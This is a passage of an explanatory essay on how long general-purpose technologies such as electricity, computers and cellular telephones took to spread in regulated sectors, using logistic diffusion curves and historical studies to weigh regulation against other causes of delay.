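# Adoption lags of general-purpose technologies in heavily regulated sectors, and what they imply for AI

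## What an adoption lag is and how regulation can lengthen it

An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its reaching a stated level of use. Economists have measured these lags for steamships, telephones, tractors and dozens of other inventions, and they often last decades. In heavily regulated sectors, such as medicine, law, finance and transport, the law limits who may supply a service, how, or at what price. Regulation is therefore an obvious possible cause of delay. But a hospital or law firm may also go without a capable technology because of its price, the way the work is paid for, or the difficulty of reorganising around it. Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend partly on how much each of these factors contributes to the lag.

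General-purpose technologies are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gives the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as likely examples. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) points out that the label is a matter of degree, since most technologies spread, improve and prompt other inventions to some extent.

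The need for further inventions delays adoption even without regulation. A general-purpose technology yields its benefits only after its users have made complementary investments in the new buildings, software, skills and routines needed to use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that when the technology's makers and users deal with each other only through ordinary market purchases, both sides innovate "too little, too late".

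### Which lag?

The same technology can have several adoption lags, depending on whether the measurement ends at first use, majority use, some depth of use (how much of an adopter's work relies on the technology), or a visible improvement in output per hour.

The length of electricity's adoption lag depends on the endpoint chosen. The Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry. Productivity growth picked up only after 1915, and adoption levelled off around 1929. Measured from 1882, the lag was therefore 12 years to the start of the electrical era, at least 33 to faster productivity growth, or about 47 to the levelling off of adoption. A comparison between electricity and a newer technology has to use the same endpoint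 for both.

Depth of use is the easiest part of adoption to overlook. A law firm where one partner occasionally searches case law with a new program counts as an adopter, and so does a firm that runs every contract through it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), reports that ChatGPT was drawing roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023. That is a remarkable figure for first use, but it is almost no guide to how much work those people did with it.

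### The diffusion curve

A diffusion curve plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time. It usually looks like a stretched S, and the standard formula for it is the logistic:

p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half of K, and the slope parameter b sets how fast the curve climbs. Under this formula, adoption grows each year by b × p × (1 − p/K), so growth is slow when there are few users to copy, fastest in the middle, and slow again when few holdouts remain.

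Copying is only one explanation of the S-shaped adoption curve. Fink and colleagues divide the theories into two kinds, both of which can produce that shape. In one, adopters respond to one another by learning or competing. In the other, adopters differ from the start, so big firms with skilled staff find the technology worthwhile earlier than small firms do.

The time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, K, depends only on b. Adoption reaches 10% of K when exp(−b(t − m)) equals 9, at t = m − ln(9)/b, and 90% when it equals 1/9, at t = m + ln(9)/b. The difference is 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.39/b years. That is about 11 years if b is 0.4 and 22 years if b is 0.2.

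In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) made this curve a practical tool for economists by fitting it to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and crop districts. He summarized the differences between places with three measures, each of which a rule can affect: when the curve started, how steeply it rose and where it leveled off.

A ban that a legislature later lifts delays the midpoint of the adoption curve but doesn't change the curve's shape. A cost that falls on every adopter, such as a compliance audit or extra insurance, lowers b. The table applies each kind of rule to a hypothetical technology with b at 0.4 that would otherwise reach its midpoint 15 years after becoming available.

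| Case | b | Years to 10% of K | Years to 50% of K | Years to 90% of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.4 | 9.5 | 15 | 20.5 |
| Ten-year ban, then lifted | 0.4 | 19.5 | 25 | 30.5 |
| Cost on every adopter, same start | 0.2 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 31.5 |

Someone who looked only at the last column could hardly tell the ban from the cost. The path before it gives them away. (Lowering b while holding m fixed would make the early adopters arrive sooner, which makes no sense for a new cost, so the last row holds the 10% date fixed and lets the midpoint slip.)

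There is decent evidence that costs flatten the adoption curve. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads in 1961. In his results, which Stokey (2018) reproduces in lecture slides, the steepness of the curve, b, rose with the profitability of the innovation and fell with the size of the investment it required. The fit is very close, but an equation with four industry constants and two coefficients can easily fit twelve data points.

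A cost can also lower K, because a small clinic for which the technology was barely worthwhile may never buy it once that cost is added. A ten-year ban probably delays adoption by somewhat less than ten years, since the product keeps improving during the ban and users can learn from places that never had one.

### The channels

Occupational licensing laws reserve certain kinds of work for people who hold a state permit, and a profession's scope of practice is the set of acts its permit covers. Suppose a pharmacy buys a machine that reliably detects strep throat. If the law reserves diagnosis and prescribing for doctors, a customer who tests positive still has to book an appointment with one. The machine is legal, but it replaces very little of the doctor's work until the law changes.

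Liability can lengthen an adoption lag by making professionals afraid to depart from common practice. Courts judge a professional accused of negligence against the standard of care, which depends heavily on what other competent practitioners do. A doctor who reads an X-ray in the ordinary way and misses a hairline fracture can argue that her colleagues would have read it the same way. If she relied on an unfamiliar program and it missed the fracture, her choice is harder to defend. Once most of her colleagues use the program, however, she runs the greater risk by going without it. Liability may therefore slow the first half of a technology's diffusion and speed up the second.

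Professional resistance occurs when members of an occupation, individually or through their associations, delay a technology. For example, a local bar association might complain to the state that a website selling fill-in-the-blank wills is practising law without a licence. Resistance can also be passive, as when a firm's senior partners never get round to the training for a new tool. Active resistance often works by getting one of the other rules tightened or enforced, which makes it hard to count separately. Comin and Hobijn, the economists who produced the best-known estimates of adoption lags, examine lobbying in a separate study.

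Some products need a regulator's approval before anyone can adopt them. A watchmaker whose device can detect an irregular heartbeat may have to show a regulator the evidence before selling it as a heart monitor. If the product stays the same, this delay happens once and moves the midpoint of adoption later. But software changes every few weeks, and if each substantial change needs a new review, the delay recurs.

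Payment rules can slow the adoption of a technology without forbidding it. A doctor could settle many questions by e-mail in three minutes, but if the insurer pays only for visits, she answers those e-mails unpaid and may also lose the fee for a visit. A public insurer's fee schedule is regulation, while a private insurer's refusal to pay is a commercial decision, though the effect on the doctor is the same.

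Rules can also delay sellers. Griliches found that hybrid corn started late in some districts because seed producers entered late where the market was thin and a local variety was expensive to develop and market. A company that needs separate permission in each of fifty states must similarly weigh the cost of entering each state against the size of its market, and will probably leave the small states until last.

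### Why a slow curve is weak evidence

Technologies can spread slowly even when no regulation holds them back, so slow adoption in a regulated sector does not prove that regulation caused the delay. Tractors took from 1910 to 1960 to spread through American farming, although no law required farmers to use horses. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) shows that a simple growth model, in which farmers switch when it is profitable and face no obstacles, predicts roughly the speed that occurred. Tractors improved throughout the period, so the early ones were a worse buy than hindsight suggests. The first models could not drive through a field of row crops without wrecking the crop. Horses needed a lot of labour, but this made them a bad bargain only once farm wages had risen.

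Because a frictionless model fits the slow adoption, the slowness alone is not evidence of frictions, though the fit does not prove there were none. Similarly, if a hospital waits ten years to adopt a piece of software, the early versions may have been poor, the price may have fallen by half, and the staff it replaces may have been paid little.

Better evidence requires a comparison in which the rule differs and little else does. Researchers can start with states that have different laws, usually using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose one state lifts a ban and use among its clinics rises from 10% to 30%, while use rises from 12% to 20% in a neighbouring state whose law doesn't change. Use rose by 20 percentage points in the first state and 8 in the second, so the estimated effect of the repeal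 is 12 percentage points.

The calculation depends on the assumption that adoption in the two states would otherwise have risen in parallel, and S-shaped curves at different stages usually don't. Suppose two states follow identical logistic curves with b at 0.4 and a ceiling of 100%, but one is four years behind. Over four years, adoption rises from 83% to 96% in the leading state and from 50% to 83% in the other. The calculation would show an effect of about 20 points even if neither state had passed a law. Several years of data from before the change help a great deal, because they show where each state was on its curve.

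The sudden removal of a rule gives even clearer evidence, particularly if an outside event forced the change. If use jumps within weeks, the rule was slowing adoption, and if use doesn't change, there was some other obstacle. Ordinary repeals are harder to interpret because legislatures tend to act when a technology is already popular, so some of the growth that follows would have happened anyway.

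The remaining approach compares people or organizations covered by a law or subsidy with similar ones it leaves out. Such rules often apply only to hospitals above a certain size, patients over a certain age, or clinics in rural counties. Both groups face the same prices and products in the same years, so a gap in adoption that opens when the rule takes effect is hard to attribute to technology. The result may not apply to users far from the cut-off.

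### The cross-country averages

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the standard reference on adoption lags, uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies have spread faster than old ones. Fink and colleagues extended the analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar power and mobile networks among others, and found an average lag of 41 years.

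The lag in these models runs from a technology's invention to the date a country starts using it, not to the date most people use it. Researchers mostly infer the starting date rather than observe it. In an earlier draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) take a measure of total use, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity or tonnage of ships, and model its logarithm as a constant, plus terms for national income, plus a steady trend, plus a multiple of ln(t − T), where T is the year of adoption. They can estimate T because the curve of ln(t − T), whose slope is 1/(t − T), is steep just after adoption and nearly flat decades later. If growth in use is slowing sharply, the country probably started recently, whereas a curve that has already straightened out suggests it started long ago. For steam and motor ships, first patented in 1788, this method gives an adoption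 date of 1813 for the United States and 1901 for Japan.

They use total output or equipment instead of a count of adopters because such data exist for far more countries and also reflect how intensively adopters use the technology. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic path when the measure includes intensity of use.

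The inference also fails fairly often. The 2008 draft excludes 394 of its 1,278 country-technology pairs because their estimated adoption dates fell more than ten years before the technology was invented. Fink and colleagues could keep only 57% of their pairs. Their abstract also gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists lags of 7 years for 3G networks and 2 years for 4G.

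An average lag of 41 or 45 years is a poor guide to one sector in one rich country, because lags vary widely. In the 2008 draft, the average is 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and the averages for individual technologies range from 5 years for MRI scanners to 118 for ships. Poor countries also raise the average. The lag for electricity averaged 57 years across countries but was about 20 in the United States.

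The estimates also do not isolate the effect of regulation. Comin and Hobijn's model uses a single term for all barriers to adoption, so it treats a bad law like any other obstacle that makes adoption more expensive. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) separates the date a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. The paper mentions interest groups that capture politics to limit a technology, but in its model these groups act like a tax that reduces intensity of use without changing the arrival date. It does not measure how much of the shortfall in use they cause.

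In Fink and colleagues' table, the average adoption lag is 13 years for heart surgery and 14 for kidney transplants. It is also 14 years for personal computers, which didn't need a medical board's approval. The samples differ (16 countries for heart surgery, 63 for computers), but the larger problem is that the lag ends roughly when a country starts doing transplants, which takes only one hospital with a willing surgeon.

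## Electricity, 1879 to 1930

Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan showed working electric light bulbs in about 1879, and American factories probably first used an electric motor to run a machine in 1883. Factory owners did not need a licence to install a motor, but electric motors did not provide half of the power capacity driving American factory machinery until about 1919. Electrification therefore shows that adoption can take decades even when users do not need legal permission.

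*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), which was written to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity, gives the best-known figures. In 1899, 3% of all American homes and 8% of urban homes had electric light. About two-fifths of Americans lived in towns, so hardly any rural homes can have had it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower driving factory machinery. Homes and factories both took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

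The two factory figures determine a logistic curve, assuming a ceiling of 100%. On this curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows at a constant rate, b. The ratio was 1 to 19 in 1899 and 1 to 1 in 1919, so 20b equals ln(19), or 2.94, and b is about 0.147. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/b, or about 30 years, from roughly 1904 to 1934.

Figures for other years provide a check on this. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the electric share of factory drive every ten years from 1899. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) adds figures for the end of the 1880s and for 1904.

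| Year | Share predicted by the curve | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1% | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | 5% | just under 5% |
| 1904 | 10% | 11% |
| 1909 | 19% | just under 25% |
| 1919 | 50% | 53% |
| 1929 | 81% | 78% |

The curve's largest error is about six percentage points, in 1909, which is decent for a curve drawn through two data points. However, the reported shares measure the capacity of installed motors, not the work they did. A factory that gave each machine its own motor often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as one where machines shared motors, so the later figures probably overstate the share of work done by electricity.

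### Why factories waited

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and more belts carried it from there to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

Many of the first factories to electrify just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could draw power from a dam upriver, but the looms ran as before. For a large plant without cheap water power, even this swap was often not worth the cost. An engineer who compared the costs in 1891 found that electricity was usually cheaper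 than steam only for small amounts of power.

Engineers then divided the long shaft into shorter ones, each with its own motor. This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, partly because a foreman could stop one group of machines while the rest kept running. But Devine puts energy at 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Even at 3%, a 25% saving on energy would cut those costs by only 0.75%, and few owners would scrap a working steam engine for that.

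Much larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, a manager could arrange the machines in the order the work required, and cranes could carry heavy parts between them. The factory could spread out on a single storey, with lighter walls and skylights, because it no longer had to support the shafting or cluster around an engine. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The manufacturers who volunteered reports were probably the satisfied ones, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

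Factory owners could get the full benefit of electricity only by rebuilding. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow pace of adoption before the 1920s largely to the fact that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the best electric plants appeared first in industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, which were already putting up new buildings to meet booming demand. Elsewhere, owners often added motors to the old shafting and waited for the building to wear out.

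Suppliers had to change too. Toolmakers had always designed their machines to run off a belt, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Few architects or engineers knew how to lay out an electric factory, and they learned one site at a time. Some power companies tried to speed up the change. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free. But group drive was not obviously obsolete, and a General Electric engineer still recommended it for many uses in 1926.

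Electricity also stayed expensive for a long time. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902. Steam turbines later made large power stations much cheaper to run than small ones, and real prices fell substantially after 1914–17. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Cheap purchased power mattered most to small firms, many of which could not afford a generator and had rented shaft power from their landlords.

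The productivity gains came in the 1920s. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 0.2% a year in American manufacturing from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the spread of motors within factories statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration. This estimate reflects an association across industries, and other things changed at the same time. David and Wright point out that real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because the war and then new laws had cut off mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganise their factories, whatever powered the machines.

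None of these histories lists a permit to use electricity among the causes of delay. The 30-year climb from 10% to 90% is therefore a useful baseline for a technology that requires its users to rebuild. It cannot show how much delay licensing adds, because manufacturing was not a licensed sector. It is also not a minimum, since a technology that needs fewer new buildings could spread much faster.

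### The British Electric Lighting Acts

The law restricted companies that sold electricity because they needed to dig up public streets to lay cables. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 is the most disputed example. *Repeated Regulatory Failures, Electric Utilities in the UK, 1882-1934* (Van der Werf, 2003), a draft history, describes its terms. A company needed approval from both the local council and Parliament, and could not charge more than a maximum price. After 21 years, the council could force it to sell at the market value of its materials, with no compensation for the profits it was making.

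This made investment less attractive as the deadline approached. A company that bought a generator in year 15 had six years to earn back its cost, less its second-hand value. Hansard records that one speaker in Parliament raised the problem on 14 August 1882, doubting that 10 or 15 years would always justify an outlay that could reach hundreds of thousands of pounds.

Very little building followed, and by 1886 only one authorised company had begun supplying electricity. By one count, Britain had 25 central power stations in 1889, while the United States had almost 2,000 in 1891. Parliament amended the Act in 1888. The amendment lengthened the 21 years to 42, required companies to be valued as going concerns, and let the Board of Trade, the responsible ministry, overrule councils that refused consent. Hundreds of suppliers then started up.

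Stock market fundraising is better evidence against the original Act because it can be dated more closely. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) count £60,000 raised in 1886 by electricity supply companies founded after 1882. The figure jumped to £561,000 in 1887, when investors expected the amendment, and was £434,000 in 1888. Many of the new companies had been waiting for the amendment.

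But the Act came at almost the same time as a financial scandal. Electrical companies raised £2.2 million in London in 1882, about half of it for Anglo-American Brush and the firms that had bought rights to its lighting system. In August, the month the Act passed, Brush's directors paid out the cash from those sales as a special dividend and as bonuses to themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed loans. The shares collapsed, and investors avoided the industry for years. Because the law and the scandal came together, we cannot tell from the drop in investment after 1882 which of them caused it.

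Kennedy and Delargy blame the crash above all, and show that determined companies could get around the Act. In Liverpool, two engineers founded a supply company in 1883 and ran their cables over the rooftops, which avoided the need for permission to use the streets. This weakens the case for blaming the law, though perhaps less than it seems to. The company was worth only £10,000 until 1887, and van der Werf notes that unauthorised suppliers tended to stay small because they could not lay lines on public land.

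The other defence of the Act is that investors had little to fear from a buyout. The companies that councils bought had earned their shareholders an average of 11.1% a year, and only one of the 17 sales before the First World War was compulsory. However, 12 of the 17 companies were founded after the 1888 amendment, so their returns are very weak evidence of what a company would have earned under the original terms.

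Cheap gas is another explanation, unrelated to the Act. In the early 1880s London's largest gas company charged 79 cents per thousand cubic feet, while the price in New York was $2.25. Shiman (1993), in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, finds that dearer coal and labour explained only 21 cents of the gap. Most of the rest was profit, inefficiency and bribes, so American gas companies could have cut their prices substantially to keep electricity out. They were slow to do so, partly because customers valued electric light for its quality. Most American cities that adopted electric street lighting paid more for it than they had for gas, typically 5 to 40% more. British councils studied the costs closely and refused to pay more. In Chelsea the bid for electric street lighting was double the gas bill. Shiman concludes that price mattered but was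 not enough on its own, and treats the Act as a contributing factor without measuring its effect.

The buyout clause delayed the start of British electricity supply by at most about six years, from 1882 to 1888. Municipal control probably did more lasting damage. Companies and councils built small systems that stopped at the town boundary, often with incompatible currents, just as engineers were learning to send power cheaply over long distances. The price caps had become irrelevant by 1919, when the median supplier collected less than one penny per kilowatt-hour, against a usual maximum of eight pence.

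### City franchises and state commissions in America

American electricity companies also needed permission to use the streets, which cities granted through franchises. In the 1880s this local control seems to have done less harm than regulation did in Britain. Kennedy and Delargy argue that it let cities try different systems and copy the ones that worked, whereas Parliament had imposed one set of terms on the whole country before anyone understood the technology.

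Franchises became more of an obstacle once the cheapest power came from large stations serving whole regions, since a network covering thirty towns might have to satisfy thirty councils. States began to take over regulation. New York and Wisconsin, for example, set up commissions to oversee electricity companies in 1907. The history blog After the American Century explains that regulators came to treat electricity supply as a natural monopoly, a service that one company can provide more cheaply than several.

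David and Wright argue that suppliers' escape from municipal regulation helped capital flow into regional networks, which helped lower the price of power. If they are right, a change in who regulated the suppliers sped up adoption by unregulated factories. They do not estimate the size of this effect, which would be hard to separate from the effect of steam turbines. Turbines became the main source of generating capacity in about 1917 and would have lowered prices a good deal under the old franchises too.

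### Britain and Japan compared with America

David and Wright find that factory electrification had fairly similar histories in the United States, Britain and Japan, despite their different supply laws. This suggests that those laws did not determine its pace. In British manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it rose from 2.2% in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back.

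Britain's later timing is consistent with the complaint about its fragmented electricity supply. Parliament did not create the Central Electricity Board until 1926, and the Board built most of a national grid between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. But by the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. A late start need not cause a lasting delay, because a country can copy technology that others have already developed.

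Japan's experience supports the idea that working steam plant caused much of the American delay. Many small Japanese weaving firms had never had steam power because they could not afford an engine. With no engine to write off, they went straight from hand looms to power looms with electric motors. By 1930 Japanese industry, using borrowed technology, had moved to electric power more completely than American industry had.

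## Computers and mobile telephones, 1950 to 2000

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Businesses had been buying computers for more than thirty years, yet American productivity growth had slowed. David compared computers with electric motors to try to explain this productivity paradox. Unlike the motor, the computer also spread through heavily regulated sectors, so we can use its history to check whether those sectors lagged. With the mobile telephone, a regulator kept the product itself off the market for years.

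Part of the answer to Solow's productivity paradox is that computers were not yet widespread. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that in 1975 only about six of 62 American industries held more than 5% of their capital in computers and software. Some industries made no substantial use of them until after 1985.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that productivity statistics are misleading while a general-purpose technology is spreading. Suppose an insurer takes 10 of its 100 clerks off their usual work for two years to redesign how it handles claims around a new computer. The national accounts largely miss the value of the redesign, so the statistics show the same staff producing less. Once the new system works, the same staff handle more claims, and the statistics count the whole improvement as productivity growth, although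 part of it is the return on the clerks' earlier work. The error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, like a J.

For one type of equipment, the error in the growth of total factor productivity is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here z is the price of a unit of equipment, and λ is its value once installed, including the accompanying training and redesign. I is the number of units bought in a year, and g_I is its growth rate. Y is the value of output, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

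Suppose every dollar spent on computers requires two dollars of unrecorded complementary investment, so that λ/z is 3, and computer purchases equal 2% of output. If purchases grow by 25% a year and the capital stock by 10%, official productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.6 percentage points. If growth in purchases later drops to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, the official figure is too high by 0.2 points. When purchases and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still training people.

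Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate λ by comparing companies' stock market values with their recorded assets. If a dollar of recorded assets goes with several dollars of market value, they attribute the excess to unrecorded investment and the cost of installing new equipment. After this correction, they put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of the effect than hardware.

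Those two figures imply that official statistics still understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. If so, the phase in which they overstate productivity growth had not begun by 2017, more than sixty years after the first commercial computers. The estimate also depends on share prices accurately reflecting hidden investment. If investors pay more for a software company because it has few competitors, or because of a stock market bubble like the one in 1999, the estimate of hidden investment rises too.

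Studies of individual firms give more direct evidence that reorganising takes time. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reviews several, including one showing that the productivity benefits of information technology took several years to appear. Another, by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, covered 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Those in large cities, where expertise was easier to hire, were more likely to run complicated internet systems for managing customers or resources. E-mail and web browsing, which needed little expertise, were slightly more common outside large cities.

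### How fast computers spread

In 1951, the US Census Bureau bought a UNIVAC I, the first modern computer in large-scale daily use. Figures for the next three decades are poor. Kominski (1988), in *Computer Use in the United States*, notes that some manufacturers estimated their own sales, but nobody had a total for the market or a count of users. In October 1984, the Bureau asked a national sample about computers for the first time.

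The table combines figures from *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999) with later ones from *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001) and *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2010).

| Year | Households with a computer | Employed adults using one at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | 24.6% |
| 1989 | 15.0% | 36.8% |
| 1993 | 22.8% | 45.8% |
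| 1997 | 36.6% | 49.8% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | – |
| 2003 | 61.8% | – |

A logistic curve through the 1984 and 2000 household figures, with a ceiling of 100%, has a slope b of about 0.155 and is within four percentage points of the other household figures. At that slope, adoption rises from 10% to 90% in about 28 years. Electric motors in factories, which like home computers could be bought without a licence, took almost the same time, 30 years.

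The similarity is odd, because the price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that a rapid fall in price may encourage buyers to wait. They also think the main obstacle for households was probably the effort of learning to use a computer.

Growth in computer use at work slowed sharply after 1993, when more than half of employees still did not use a computer. In 1997 about three-quarters of managers and professionals used one, compared with 17% of machine operators and labourers. The ceiling on workplace use of 1990s computers was probably well below 100%.

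### Banks, insurers and the back office

Some of the most heavily regulated businesses in America were among the first to computerise. Life insurers such as Metropolitan Life were early private buyers of large computers in the mid-1950s. At the end of that decade, Bank of America began processing cheques with a system called ERMA, which read account numbers printed in magnetic ink.

The finance industry still had a large lead in 1984, when the Census Bureau began asking about computer use. That year, 44% of men and 60% of women in finance, insurance and real estate used a computer at work, according to Kominski. That is about 53% of the industry's workers, and the workforce as a whole was still slightly below that level in 1997. By then the industry's share was 81%, the highest of any industry. The share was about 41% in wholesale and retail trade, where most shops need no special permission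 to sell their goods.

Insurers and banks bought computers for back-office work such as recording payments, calculating premiums and sending out statements. Unlike diagnosing a patient or advising a client on the law, this work was not legally reserved for licensed professionals. If anything, regulation added to it, since insurers had to keep records for their supervisors and file accounts with them, and computers helped them comply. Hospitals also generally computerised their billing long before their clinical work.

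The Census figures for men and women in the same industry indirectly support this distinction. In transport, communications and utilities, 74% of women used a computer at work in 1997, compared with 42% of men. In mining, the figures were 92% and 38%. Newburger explains the gap mainly by occupation, since the women more often worked in offices and the men more often operated machinery. Men and women in a railway company worked under the same regulator, so regulation of the sector cannot easily explain the gap.

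These numbers do not establish that regulation sped up computing in finance, because banks would have had millions of cheques to process under almost any law. The survey also counted anyone who directly used a computer, however little, so it measures whether people used computers, not how much. But it does show that not all regulated sectors were late to adopt them.

The way firms were organised could also slow adoption within a regulated sector. Forman and Gron, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, found that insurers adopted the internet faster if they were integrated with their sales agents. An insurer that relied on independent agents had to worry that the agents would use its online system to find customers and then sell them a competitor's policy.

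### The delay in licensing cellular telephones

A cellular telephone company needs radio frequencies, and in the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may use them. The FCC opened an inquiry into frequencies for mobile telephones in 1968. The technology was ready for service in the early 1970s, according to Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), but commercial service began only in late 1983, in Chicago.

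The main dispute was over who should run the service. AT&T, which had invented cellular telephony and owned most of the country's local telephone companies, argued that a single network per city would use the frequencies most efficiently. Its would-be competitors wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T, because mobile phones might one day compete with its landlines. The FCC changed its mind more than once before settling on two companies per city in the early 1980s. One licence went to the local telephone company. The FCC planned to award the other through hearings comparing the applicants, but encouraged them to form partnerships when litigation threatened to delay the hearings. It used lotteries in smaller places.

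Hausman estimates that cellular service in America was delayed by seven to ten years, which may be too long. He notes that Japan and Scandinavia had cellular service first, but Japan's opened in 1979 and the Nordic network in 1981, only two to four years before America's. Those countries' state telephone monopolies may also have been slow, but the dates leave some doubt that a public network was practical in 1973.

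### Putting a price on the delay

Hausman values a missing product by treating it as one whose price is so high that nobody buys it. Call the lowest such price p*. If the product then goes on sale at price p and people buy a quantity Q, their gain is roughly the triangle under the demand curve:

gain ≈ ½ × Q × (p* − p)

Nobody observes p*, so he inferred it from how demand responded to actual prices. He used data from the thirty largest metropolitan areas for 1989–93, where a month of average use cost from $55 in Buffalo to $125 in New York. After controlling for income, population, commuting time and the year, he estimated a price elasticity of −0.51, meaning a 1% higher price goes with about 0.5% fewer subscribers.

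If demand is a straight line, consumers' gain from cellular service equals total spending divided by twice the size of the price elasticity. Americans spent about $24 billion on cellular service in 1996, so an elasticity of 0.51 implies a gain of about $23.5 billion a year. Hausman's own figure on this basis is $24.2 billion a year, which he regards as a lower bound.

Hausman's higher estimate, $49.8 billion, uses a demand curve with the same elasticity at every price. When that elasticity is below one in size, the curve implies an infinite gain, because some customers would pay any price. He avoids this by counting only the gain since 1985, when his subscriber data begin. The standard error is $22.6 billion, so the estimate is imprecise even if the curve is right.

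He also raises the lower bound to $31.2 billion by assuming that the keenest customer would pay $125 a month. But he seems to have added the $125 to the average bill of $48.84. If $125 is the total that customer would pay, the 42 million subscribers would gain about $19 billion.

To find the cost of the delay, Hausman imagines that by 1983 Americans had already had cellular service for ten years. He then calculates what they lost that year by not having it, in 1994 dollars:

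| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year |
|---|---|
| Same price and number of users as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and half the demand | $16.7 billion |

For the whole delay, he puts the loss at close to $100 billion.

The weakest assumption is that a phone service in 1983 could have resembled the one in 1994. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, objected in a comment published with the paper that handsets had cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 by 1991. A price only 50% higher is hard to reconcile with that difference. An earlier launch would have used even more primitive electronics, since Intel introduced its first microprocessor only in 1971. Rosston also noted that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given each area a single operator, so a faster decision might have produced a monopoly. Neither man was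 disinterested, since Rosston worked for the FCC and Hausman had testified for local telephone companies in a separate FCC proceeding.

The economist Ariel Pakes, who also commented on the paper, distrusted the statistical model because it extends the demand curve to prices nobody had faced. He still found the lower bound believable, since some business customers would surely value a mobile phone at more than $100 a month. His reasoning is better evidence for the value of cellular service in the 1990s than for the loss in 1983. A loss of many billions of dollars over the whole delay is plausible, but the $100 billion figure is little more than an informed guess.

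Hausman's calculation assumes that the FCC was responsible for the delay. Comparisons of stricter and lighter rules offer better evidence that telecommunications regulation held back new services. *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (2002) uses a period of lighter FCC regulation as an experiment and estimates that firms would have introduced 62% more services over the study period without the stricter rules. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, finds that expected approval delays nearly disappeared after the state moved away from rate-of-return regulation. However, both studies count services without measuring their value, and a minor calling feature is worth far less than a mobile network.

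### Slow uptake after approval

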